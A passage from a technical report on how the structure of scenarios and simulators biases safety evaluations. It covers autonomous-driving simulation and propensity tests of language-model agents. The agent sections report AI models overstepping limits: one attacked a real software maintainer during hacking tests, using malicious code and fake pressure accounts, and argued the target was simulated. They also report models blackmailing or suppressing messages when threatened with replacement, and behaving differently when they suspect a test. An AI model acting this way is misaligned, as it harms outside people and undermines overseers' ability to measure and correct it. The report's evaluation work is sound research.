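| Braking ahead | 4,820 | 2,202 | 1,303 | 6 | 15 |

All four models are meant to represent a skilled and attentive human, yet their collision counts in the braking scenarios differ by a factor of up to 367. When a simulation uses a driver model as a benchmark or as another road user, the choice of model is a structural assumption.

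De Gelder and Op den Camp counted failures by three criteria: a collision, a time to collision below one second, and a "brake threat number" of at least 0.8, which means that avoiding a collision would take nearly all of the car's braking ability. They then checked whether each simplified scenario gave the same verdict as its recorded original. Recall is the share of the original failures that the simplified version reproduces, and precision is the share of the simplified version's failures that also occur in the original. The F1 score combines them:

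F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

Suppose 100 recorded runs fail, and the simplified versions reproduce 80 of these failures and add 40 false alarms. Recall is 0.80, precision is 0.67 and F1 is 0.73. A simplification that reproduced 80 failures, missed 40 and added 20 false alarms would also have an F1 of 0.73, but the first would make the failure rate 20% too high and the second would make it 17% too low. With equal numbers of misses and false alarms, the estimated failure rate would be exactly right even though some runs were misclassified. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest that recall alone may be enough for safety purposes, although some safe systems would then fail.

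The simplest description of a cut-in assumes that the vehicle changes lanes instantly. This assumption generally produced many false alarms, because the following car had less time to react than in the recording. The exception was Reg157 under the two criteria other than collisions, where the acceleration of the vehicle cutting in mattered more than the timing of its lane change.

Other simplifications hid failures. In cut-outs, combining an instantaneous lane change with constant speeds missed so many failures of RSS and FSM that the F1 score for each was almost zero. When the researchers allowed constant acceleration, the results were nearly the same whether the lane change was instantaneous or not, so the constant speeds were probably much of the problem. For braking events, replacing the recorded speeds with a straight line or a smooth curve also missed many failures, presumably because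 it removed the moments of hardest braking.

Reg157 had a perfect F1 score in the braking scenarios under two of the criteria, but this is weak evidence about the simplifications. It failed both criteria in 4,819 of 4,820 recorded runs, so almost any description would have led to the same verdicts.

The recorded scenarios also differ from real traffic. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements even after the researchers have moved the following car closer. Some cut-in collisions occur because the recorded vehicle drives into the side of the following car, when a real driver might have waited. The comparison therefore measures only the error added by the simplified description, not the total error of the simulation.

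### How many parameters a scenario needs

Adding parameters can make a scenario more accurate, but the evaluator then has to estimate how often each combination of values occurs. If each parameter's range is divided into five sections, three parameters give 125 combinations, with about three recorded cut-ins for each. Five parameters give 3,125 combinations, most with no recorded cut-ins.

De Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric*, propose letting the data choose the parameters. Their method starts with a full description of each scenario, such as a vehicle's speed at many moments. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, then finds the combinations of these numbers that vary most between scenarios. The first *d* combinations account for this share of the variation:

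share = (σ₁² + … + σ_d²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_N²)

The singular values σ measure how much the scenarios vary along each of the *N* combinations. The evaluator can keep enough combinations to account for, say, 95% of the variation. To estimate the joint distribution of those combinations, the method places a small bump of probability around each recorded scenario and adds the bumps together. The paper also compares generated scenarios with recorded ones by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least movement needed to turn one set into the other.

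A scenario description can preserve nearly all the variation in traffic but lose the detail that determines whether a car crashes. De Gelder and Op den Camp criticize the earlier metric on these grounds, because it does not consider simulation outcomes. In their tests, four or five data-driven parameters generally worked best for cut-ins, but five were not enough for cut-outs with RSS or FSM. The right number depends on the policy and the failure criterion, so an evaluator should repeat the comparison with recorded scenarios when either changes.

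### The same tests in different simulators

Two simulators given the same scenario parameters may produce different test results. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a pedestrian warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a simple scene with a straight road, one car and one pedestrian, and varied only five inputs: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two-dimensional position.

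In each simulator, a search found 400 dangerous scenarios. The system failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of those found with PreScan and 236 of those found with Pro-SiVIC. When the researchers ran each set in the other simulator, only 78 of PreScan's 229 failures recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of Pro-SiVIC's 236 recurred in PreScan. The system failed only in Pro-SiVIC on another 38 of PreScan's scenarios, so the same 400 scenarios produced 229 failures in PreScan and 116 in Pro-SiVIC.

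The apparent causes of failure also differed. The researchers fitted decision trees, which split the scenarios by input values to separate failures from successes. In PreScan, most failures occurred when the car was faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed distinguished most failures. Some of this difference may come from the two searches producing different scenarios, but it suggests that a ranking of parameters may not carry over to another simulator. The only pattern consistent across both simulators was that every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more led to a failure.

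When most scenarios are harmless, two simulators can agree on most verdicts but rarely agree on which scenarios fail. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a detailed simulator and a faster one that simplifies sensing, vehicle physics or both. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. But only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators, which was 4% to 7% of those that failed in at least one.

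The researchers write that the faster simulators missed failures more often than they reported false ones, but the paper's precision and recall figures imply the opposite. Misses were nonetheless common during the later searches. The team took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed for one driving task and 16% for another.

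Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, compared three simulators on lane keeping. On average, 47% of the failures found with one simulator recurred consistently in the other two. When the search used two simulators at once, the share that recurred in the third rose to 70%. The best pair depended on the driving system. Of the failures found with BeamNG and Donkey, 99% recurred in the third simulator for one system, but 25% did for another.

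### Replacing the other drivers

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes two versions of the surrounding traffic in nuPlan, a widely used benchmark for planners (the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path). In one, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. In the other, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a vehicle's speed to the vehicle ahead. The designers left pedestrians and cyclists unable to react in either version because their behaviour is hard to model, so changing the settings of nuPlan's standard traffic models can't show the effect of a pedestrian stepping back from the car.

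IDM vehicles do not respond to cars in the next lane. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by replacing them with a model trained on recorded traffic and retesting 14 planners. Nearly all overall scores fell and the ranking changed, although many planners did better in lane changes and turns. In the hardest scenarios, the performance of planners trained on data dropped abruptly, while rule-based planners still drove at a reasonable basic level.

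Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, made a similar replacement with a different learned model. They also tested a single planner on difficult scenarios with five versions of the surrounding traffic:

| Model of the other vehicles | Collision rate of the tested car |
|---|---|
| Recorded movements | 1.53% |
| IDM | 2.33% |
| Learned, plans the whole sequence in advance | 8.92% |
| Learned and reactive (an earlier model, Nexus) | 1.75% |
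| Learned and reactive (Peng and colleagues' model) | 1.45% |

The same planner's collision rate varied by a factor of six. Replacing IDM with either reactive learned model made this planner look safer, whereas Hagedorn and colleagues found that IDM made most planners look better than they were. The two studies use different measures, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but "more realistic traffic" does not have one predictable effect on a risk estimate.

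Part of the change in scores may come from the scoring rules. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) points out that some of nuPlan's rules reward staying close to what the recorded human driver did. When the other vehicles react, the human's path may no longer be available, and a planner loses points for leaving it even if it drives well. An evaluator who replaces the traffic model should therefore look at collisions separately from scores that reward similarity to the human driver.

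### Fitting the simulation to real data

Real data can rule out some structures. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with a standard deviation. They then compared two assumptions about how actual acceleration deviates from the prediction. The usual choice, a Gaussian distribution, makes large deviations extremely rare. Their alternative gives them much more weight:

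P(deviation of more than *s* standard deviations) = (1 + s/a)^(−1/|k|)

The constant *a* sets the scale, and a larger |k| makes extreme deviations more common. With *a* fixed at 5 and |k| at its fitted average of about 0.21, 3.7% of deviations exceed five predicted standard deviations, compared with 0.00006% under a Gaussian distribution.

In simulated motorway traffic, drivers with Gaussian deviations covered 35.3 million miles without a crash. At the real rate of about two crashes per million miles, they would have crashed about 70 times. Drivers whose deviations had the heavier tail crashed 3.1 times per million miles, which is statistically compatible with the real rate. This comparison is imprecise, though, because the reported test statistic implies that the simulation contained only about four crashes.

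Part of the Gaussian model's error may also be an ordinary parameter error. Under the average fitted curve, the true standard deviation is about 2.2 times the predicted one. A Gaussian with that wider spread would put 2.3% of deviations beyond five predicted standard deviations, which is close to the fitted curve's share, though it would still fall off too fast further out.

A simulation with the wrong structure can also match the data if its parameters compensate for the error. Suppose an evaluator knows only that policy B fails in 2% of real runs. A two-regime model without recovery fits this record if *p* is 0.02. If the adverse regime has a 10% chance of ending at each step and can return later, the model fits equally well with *p* = 0.148. For policy A, the first model predicts a failure probability of 7.8% and the second predicts 12.6%, even if A incurs its penalty only once per run.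 The evaluator cannot tell from the data on B which model is right, but the choice affects predictions for other policies.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a calibration that carries this risk. The method adjusts the probability of each kind of error by simulated drivers until the simulated mix of crash types matches real statistics. It assumes that each kind of error causes crashes in proportion to how often it occurs. If the simulated drivers recover from errors too well, the calibration can compensate by making them err more often. The overall figures would match, but the simulation could still be wrong about an automated car that gives other drivers more or less room to recover.

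Checking a simulation against several kinds of data makes such compensation harder. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026), a conventional driver model and a machine-learning model both reproduced the traffic volumes at real intersections to within the recommended tolerance, so traffic counts alone could not be used to tell them apart. But the conventional model's vehicles followed nearly identical paths, while the machine-learning model's varied much as human drivers' paths do.

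### Switching between structures

An evaluator with several plausible structures can treat the choice between them as one more parameter. The scenario generator draws a structure at random for each setting, and the analysis gives this switch its own share of the variance. For policy B, with *p* at 0.01 or 0.04 and all four combinations equally likely, the failure probabilities are:

| | Adverse regime never ends | 10% chance of ending per step |
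|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0014 |
| *p* = 0.04 | 0.0400 | 0.0054 |

The switch alone explains 51% of the variance, *p* alone explains 31%, and their interaction explains the remaining 18%. Finding out whether the adverse regime can end is therefore more useful here than measuring *p*. The equal weights are a judgement, however. The average is 0.0250 without recovery and 0.0034 with it, so separate results for each structure are more informative than the overall average of 0.0142.

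Running every setting in several simulators often takes too much computing time. In SimFusion, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the scenario parameters whether a simpler simulator and a detailed one would agree, and used the detailed one wherever agreement seemed doubtful. This method found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using the detailed simulator alone for the same computing time. Such a classifier could also show an evaluator for which parameter values the choice of simulator matters most. But this approach assumes the detailed simulator is correct, and that simulator has structural assumptions too.

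The alternatives may also share an error. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco assume that a failure in all three of their simulators is a real defect, but two of the three use the same game engine, Unity, and both treat vehicles as rigid bodies. The same problem of shared causes arose with the BMW sensors. Agreement among three simulators is strong evidence only to the extent that their errors would differ.

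Disagreement between simulators does not prove that a failure is false. According to Borg and colleagues, PreScan concentrates on physics and Pro-SiVIC on sensors, so a real sensor failure might well appear only in Pro-SiVIC. A team that discarded every failure found in only one simulator could discard the most accurate result.

Tests with real vehicles can show that all the simulators are wrong. Crashes are too rare to compare directly in most projects, but evaluators can compare things that are easier to observe, such as sensor readings, braking and following distances. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real driving. Only 61 reported measures of more than one of perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even with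 several types of measure, an evaluator would have to correct a difference between simulation and reality and rerun the policy to find out whether that difference changes the test result.

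## Written scenarios for language-model agents

Language-model agents receive most of their input as text, such as instructions, emails, files and tool outputs. The scenario parameters in a test of these agents are therefore mostly choices of wording and set-up. The evaluator decides what goal the agent has, how much pressure it is under, which tools it can use and how realistic the setting seems. Unlike a car's speed, a threat to replace the agent has no natural range, and nobody knows how often agents receive such threats in ordinary use.

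*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tests agents on outreach work for a business and applies pressure through messages from a manager. The conditions include no pressure, one instruction to broaden the outreach, three complaints about the number of people reached, and six complaints that escalate over a working day. No message permits the agent to break a rule, so any breach originates with the agent. The conditions are ordered by pressure, but the scale has no unit. Six complaints need not be twice as much pressure as three, so a derivative with respect to pressure has no clear meaning. Different wording at the same level of pressure might also have a different effect.

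The value that the evaluator sets may also never reach the agent. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive reports by agents, pressure can come from an altered file or a usage limit on a service. An agent that never opens the file or calls the service does not encounter the pressure, so the benchmark logs the pressure set and the pressure delivered separately. If a limit raises the failure rate by 20 percentage points among agents that run into it, but only half do, comparing runs with and without the limit will show an increase of about 10 points.

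*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes pressure written into the prompt from pressure that builds up during a session as the permitted actions become slower, costlier or impossible. The second kind depends on what the agent has already done, so an evaluator can make it more likely but cannot set it directly, as they could set the speed of a simulated car.

### Replaying the July incident

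In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, the usual safeguards against hacking were off, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the task that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

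During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It might have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by changing the information available to the model. In long sessions, software periodically replaces the history with a summary so that the model can keep working. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the replies to its commands.

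The researchers ran 25 rollouts at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. They counted a rollout as an attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer. Mythos 5 attacked in every rollout even with all 16 clarifications. The clarifications did change its answers to direct questions. With about four of them in the summary, it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The attacks dropped, to 3 of 25, only when the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK.

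With 25 rollouts, a result of 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of about 86% to 100%, and a result of 3 out of 25 with a true rate of about 3% to 31%. The clarifications may therefore have had a modest effect hidden by the 100% ceiling. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information.

The model also gave reasons to dismiss the information. For instance, it argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This complicates any test in which "the target is real" is a scenario parameter, because the evaluator controls the text but not what the model concludes from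 it.

The wording of a question can affect the results as much as the wording of the scenario. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap between answers and behaviour remained in three models.

### Switching features on and off together

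The replays varied the number of clarifications, so they cannot show which of the 16 most affected the model's answers. A factorial design can separate such effects. The evaluator tests every combination of features switched on or off, then compares the average results.

In an invented test with 100 rollouts per combination, an agent might break its rules at these rates:

| | No deadline | Deadline |
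|---|---|---|
| No goal conflict | 2% | 4% |
| Goal conflict | 6% | 24% |

"Goal conflict" means that the agent's stated goal is at odds with what its users want. It raises the failure rate by 4 points without a deadline and by 20 with one, so its main effect is the average, 12 points. The main effect of the deadline is the average of 2 and 18, or 10 points. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of goal conflict, 16 points, though some textbooks halve it. An evaluator who started from the top left cell and changed one feature at a time would have expected 8% for the last cell.

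Every rollout contributes to the estimates of both main effects, which makes the design efficient. Each main effect has a standard error of about 2.7 points here. The interaction's standard error is twice as large, so measuring it with the same precision would take four times as many rollouts.

Whether two features interact also depends on the scale used to measure failure. Many analyses of such tests use odds, the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. A model with no interaction, in which goal conflict and the deadline each multiply the odds by a fixed factor, gives failure rates of 1.2%, 4.8%, 6.8% and 23.2% for the four cells. With only 100 rollouts per cell, the evaluator could not reject this model, even though the same data show a clear interaction in percentage points.

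In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind at AISI, varying 12 features, including goal conflict, a threat to replace the AI, human review of its actions, instructions to act independently, the calendar date and the amount of irrelevant text. Each feature had two to eight possible values, which gave more than seven million combinations, so the researchers drew each feature's value at random. They collected 628,653 rollouts from 23 models in 11 environments. In one environment, an assistant sorts a chief executive's messages and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

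They then fitted a logistic regression:

log(odds of failure) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, and each function *c* gives the effect of a feature's value. The constant *b* differs for every pair of model and environment, so that the effects are not distorted by a model that generally behaves badly or an environment that is generally tempting. An effect that doubles the odds raises a failure rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues prefer this scale because a rise from 1% to 5% counts as larger on it than a rise from 50% to 54%. That is sensible for explaining behaviour, but someone estimating risk has to convert back to percentages, since doubling the odds adds about one failure per hundred rollouts when the failure rate is 1% and 17 when it is 33%.

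The regression has no interaction terms. It can still represent features that together raise the failure rate by more percentage points than the sum of their separate effects, as the invented test illustrates, but it cannot represent a feature that raises the failure rate in some conditions and lowers it in others.

The largest effects came from giving the agent a goal, creating a goal conflict, forbidding behaviour that humans would disapprove of, and telling the agent how independently to act. Of the clear effects of a goal or goal conflict, 92% were increases in unsanctioned behaviour. Whether the behaviour would achieve anything had little effect. The researchers take this as some evidence that the models were not driven mainly by consequences, though they note that they had made this feature subtler than the conflicts and threats.

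They also asked how much of the explained behaviour came from strategic features, those that should matter to an agent pursuing its own ends. If A is the improvement in fit from adding only the strategic features, B from only the others, and C from all 12, their measure is:

strategic share = (A − B + C) / 2C

The measure averages how much the strategic features improve the fit when added before the other features and when added after them, then divides that average by the improvement from both groups together. This applies the Shapley principle to two groups of features. The strategic features' share was slightly above one half, and between 30% and 70% for most models.

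Averages over models can hide opposite effects. Adding more irrelevant text increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and decreased it in Meta's. A large effect can also have a harmless cause. In one environment, the most recent Claude models in the study almost never disobeyed unless there was a goal conflict, but in the transcripts they often failed to send the requested email because they had stopped to ask the user for clarification.

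Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues built their experiments on Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment", in which Lynch and colleagues found that models facing replacement would resort to blackmail in a fictional setting. Both studies varied threats and goal conflicts, and their results agree in direction. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues added more features and varied all of them independently, but the behaviour they measured was often milder than blackmail.

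Pressure has had less consistent effects than goal conflict. *PropensityBench* (2025) sends an agent increasingly urgent messages from simulated authorities and records when it switches from a permitted tool to a prohibited one. Some models switched earlier than others. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), telling models what they stood to gain lowered the average rate of distorted information from 36.7% to 32.5%. Emphasising the goal tended to raise the rate, but the effect varied by scenario, with more distortion in medical claims and less in album sales. A sensitivity analysis with a single "pressure" parameter would average over these differences.

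### Scenario variation and run-to-run variation

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the July attack was an isolated case. Each challenge had a clearly stated target, and they recorded whether models attacked someone else. The agent begins with a summary of its failed attempts so far. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of 500 rollouts, five for each scenario.

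That figure could mean that the model has a 60% chance of attacking in every scenario. It could also mean that it always attacks in 60 of them and never in the other 40. A hierarchical model separates these possibilities by giving every scenario *j* its own failure probability:

θⱼ is drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution

Yⱼ, the number of failures in *m* rollouts, is drawn from a Binomial(m, θⱼ) distribution

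The first line describes variation between scenarios and the second variation between runs of the same scenario. The Beta distribution is a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with a mean of a/(a + b). Taking a = 1.2 and b = 0.8 for illustration gives a mean of 60% with a wide spread. The two kinds of variation leave different traces in the counts:

| Expected number of scenarios out of 100 | Same 60% everywhere | Beta(1.2, 0.8) |
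|---|---|---|
| No failure in five rollouts | 1 | 10 |
| Failure in all five rollouts | 8 | 26 |

The evaluator fits *a* and *b* by finding the values that make the observed counts most likely. The uncertainty of the average rate over *J* scenarios then follows from:

variance of the average = Var(θ)/J + E[θ(1 − θ)]/(J × m)

With 100 scenarios and five rollouts each, the standard error is 2.2 points if every scenario has the same rate and 3.3 points with the spread above. Unlimited rollouts of the same 100 scenarios would reduce the 3.3 points only to 2.8, while doubling the number of scenarios, still with five rollouts each, would reduce it to 2.4. Writing new scenarios is therefore usually a better use of effort than running more rollouts, provided the new scenarios are not just rewordings of one plot.

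Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, which can also capture separate groups of easy and hard cases. They used five attempts per question on mathematics and science benchmarks to estimate how models would do across 60 attempts. Their average errors were 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with about 13 to 15 for a naive calculation from each question's observed success rate. They also apply the method to prompts instead of questions to estimate the distribution of performance across wordings. None of their data concern misconduct by agents, and they assume that attempts at a given case are independent. They recommend measuring the quantity directly when there are enough attempts to do so.

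*Propensity Inference* accounts for only part of the variation between scenarios. Its constant *b* lets the overall failure rate differ between environments, but its pooled regressions assume that each feature has the same effect in all of them. There are only 11 environments, and some are variants of one another, so the intervals for those effects are probably too narrow for predicting behaviour in a new environment.

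### Rates that collapse and rates that persist

When a failure rate falls sharply after a small change to a scenario, the original rate is sometimes an artefact of the wording, because evaluators often rewrite a scenario until it produces the failure they are looking for. Suppose 40 wordings all have a true failure rate of 5%, and the evaluator tries each one 20 times. The wording with the most failures will almost certainly have a measured rate of at least 15%, and has nearly an even chance of 20% or more. If the evaluator then removes a threat from that wording and runs it again, the rate will probably fall towards 5% even if the threat had no effect.

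Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues call this problem circular analysis. Early versions of their environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they too had to revise them. To limit the bias, they tested each revision on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. This protects the comparison between features, but the researchers had still adjusted the environments to produce failures.

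The July replays show how the inference can go wrong. Adding a short DO NOT ATTACK section to a long summary cut the attacks from 25 of 25 to 3 of 25. Mythos 5 had already made the same attack against a real person on the open internet, so the attack was not an artefact. The drop shows that an explicit prohibition usually works, but many sessions will not contain one. An evaluator can check for an artefact by repeating the original wording with fresh rollouts and then trying several paraphrases with the same meaning. If the rate stays about the same in both tests but falls when the meaning changes, the feature probably has a real effect.

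A rate that stays the same across many changes to a scenario still may not hold in deployment. Mythos 5 attacked at all nine levels of clarification, but all of those rollouts started from the same session, just as the model was about to submit malicious code. The 100% attack rate is therefore the probability that the model would continue an attack it had already begun. In the original test, which started from the beginning, only 9 of 43 runs involved unsanctioned actions of any kind.

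A rate of zero can be equally misleading, as the results from the 100 scenarios suggest:

| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
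| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

(The GPT models are OpenAI's and the rest are Anthropic's. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 rollouts, so its rate may be too low.)

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 usually said it held back because it had met, or expected to meet, practical barriers. Its rate might rise with better tools or an easier target. In the replays, where the attack was already under way, GPT-5.5 often continued it and Opus 5.5 never did. All 100 scenarios were hacking challenges, so even a rate that held across all of them would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in other roles, such as an office assistant.

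### Awareness of being tested

Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Awareness works as a hidden variable, because the evaluator does not set it and can observe it only indirectly. In a given scenario:

failure rate = P(aware) × failure rate when aware + P(unaware) × failure rate when unaware

Suppose a model attacks in 60% of rollouts when it doesn't suspect a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of rollouts, its measured failure rate is about 59%. If a later version suspects a test in 95% of rollouts, the measured rate is 3%, even though both versions would behave identically with real users when they don't suspect a test.

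In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the rollouts analysed, while the later Anthropic models with much lower attack rates in the table above did so far more often. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the improvement to better alignment. When asked afterwards what the test was for, Mythos 5 identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question itself may prompt the suspicion, but a model can also suspect a test without writing it down, so neither figure establishes how aware Mythos 5 was.

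A model can also suspect that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting an alignment test. This could raise the failure rate, since an attack on a simulated person harms nobody. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of rollouts, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret, although it was still breaking the rules of its task. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because models say so in real settings too. They cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for such statements in the company's internal use of its own models.

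Scenario features can change a model's awareness of being tested as well as its behaviour. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues found that goal conflicts, threats, human review and the efficacy of the action all changed the odds that Claude 4.5 models would spontaneously remark on being tested, generally by a factor of two or less. The measured effect of a goal conflict may therefore reflect greater suspicion of a test as well as stronger temptation. Discarding the rollouts in which the model mentions a test does not solve this. The remaining rollouts with a goal conflict are those in which the model failed to notice something odd, and they may differ in other ways from the remaining rollouts without one.

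One remedy is to make the setting more realistic. *AutoHoney* describes a pipeline that tests whether models will scheme, meaning covertly act on goals their designers did not intend. The pipeline places opportunities to scheme in real production codebases, where a model has fewer artificial details to notice, and researchers can vary these opportunities by changing parameters.

### From a scenario's rate to a frequency in use

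Even a model that suspects nothing in a perfectly realistic scenario gives only one of the two numbers needed for a forecast:

frequency in use = the sum over scenarios of (how often the scenario occurs) × (failure rate in that scenario)

Suppose an agent reaches a dead end in a hacking task, with internet access and an outsider it could attack, in one session per 100,000. A failure rate of 60% would then mean six attacks per million sessions. If the situation arises in only one session per 10 million, the same failure rate would mean six attacks per 100 million. An evaluator could spend months refining the 60% estimate without reducing this hundredfold uncertainty. Averaging over 100 scenarios does not help, because the average gives each scenario a weight of 1%, and nobody chose those weights to match real use.

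Records of past sessions can supply some of the missing frequencies, but the rates depend on which sessions are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests with possible internet access found three such cases, or one in 47,000. A later search of about 481 million transcripts, many from ordinary evaluations and training, found the same three and one more, or one in 120 million. The first stage of that search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, so such an incident was probably impossible in most of the others.

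All four incidents happened in tests that one partner company built. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The frequency of such incidents therefore depended heavily on how often people made that mistake, which no test of the model's propensities could have measured.

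## Models of misuse and public measures whose inputs are expert judgements

Some models of AI misuse need numbers that no records can supply, such as how many criminals will use AI to break into networks next year. Modellers ask experts, or language models playing the part of experts, for estimates and combine them in a simulation. The output may be a sum of money or the number of months by which a public measure delays a danger. A computer can easily repeat these simulations millions of times, so sampling error hardly matters. The uncertainty comes from the judgements and from how the simulation combines them.

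### Four factors behind a damage figure

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed this approach for AI misuse in detail. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the harm from one type of cyberattack as a product:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

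The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of the steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, because an attempt succeeds only if every step does.

The researchers first use incident reports and historical rates to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. An outside expert then reviews the estimates. To test whether a reviewer would simply accept the figures, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test involved only one person.

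Next, experts estimate how AI would change each factor. For each question, they suppose that a particular task from a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) is the hardest the AI could reliably solve, and estimate the value the factor would then take. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

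A program fits a probability distribution to each answer. For quantities without a natural upper limit, it uses the PERT distribution, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where *a* and *b* are its minimum and maximum and *m* is the most likely value. The simulation draws a value for every factor, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times.

The resulting spread describes uncertainty about average annual damage, not how damage varies from year to year. A CVaR calculated from it would therefore reflect the most pessimistic beliefs about that average, and damage in a bad year may be far higher. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate the total where rare, enormous losses matter, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

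### Finding the dominant factor

An invented example shows how the uncertainties combine:

| Factor | Best guess | 90% range | High end ÷ low end | Share of variance on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 50 to 200 | 4 | 6% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 3.3 to 30 | 9 | 16% |
| Probability of success | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 4 | 6% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $50,000 to $5 million | 100 | 71% |

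The best guesses multiply to $10 million a year. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(annual damage) = log(attackers) + log(attempts) + log(probability) + log(damage per success)

If the factors are independent, the variances of their four logarithms add up. If each factor also has a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on the logarithmic scale), the standard deviation of its logarithm is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio in the fourth column. For damage per success, log₁₀ 100 is 2, and its square is 4. The squares for the other three factors are 0.36, 0.91 and 0.36, so damage per success accounts for 4 ÷ 5.64, or 71%, of the variance. Knowing the other three factors exactly would remove less than a third of the variance.

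On the ordinary dollar scale, damage per success explains only 41% of the variance by itself, and interactions explain more than half, because a high value of one factor magnifies the effect of all the others. The logarithmic scale removes these interactions and makes the ranking easy to read. But it gives an increase from $1 million to $2 million the same weight as one from $1 billion to $2 billion, and someone responsible for the losses would not consider those equal.

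### Nine models of cyberattacks

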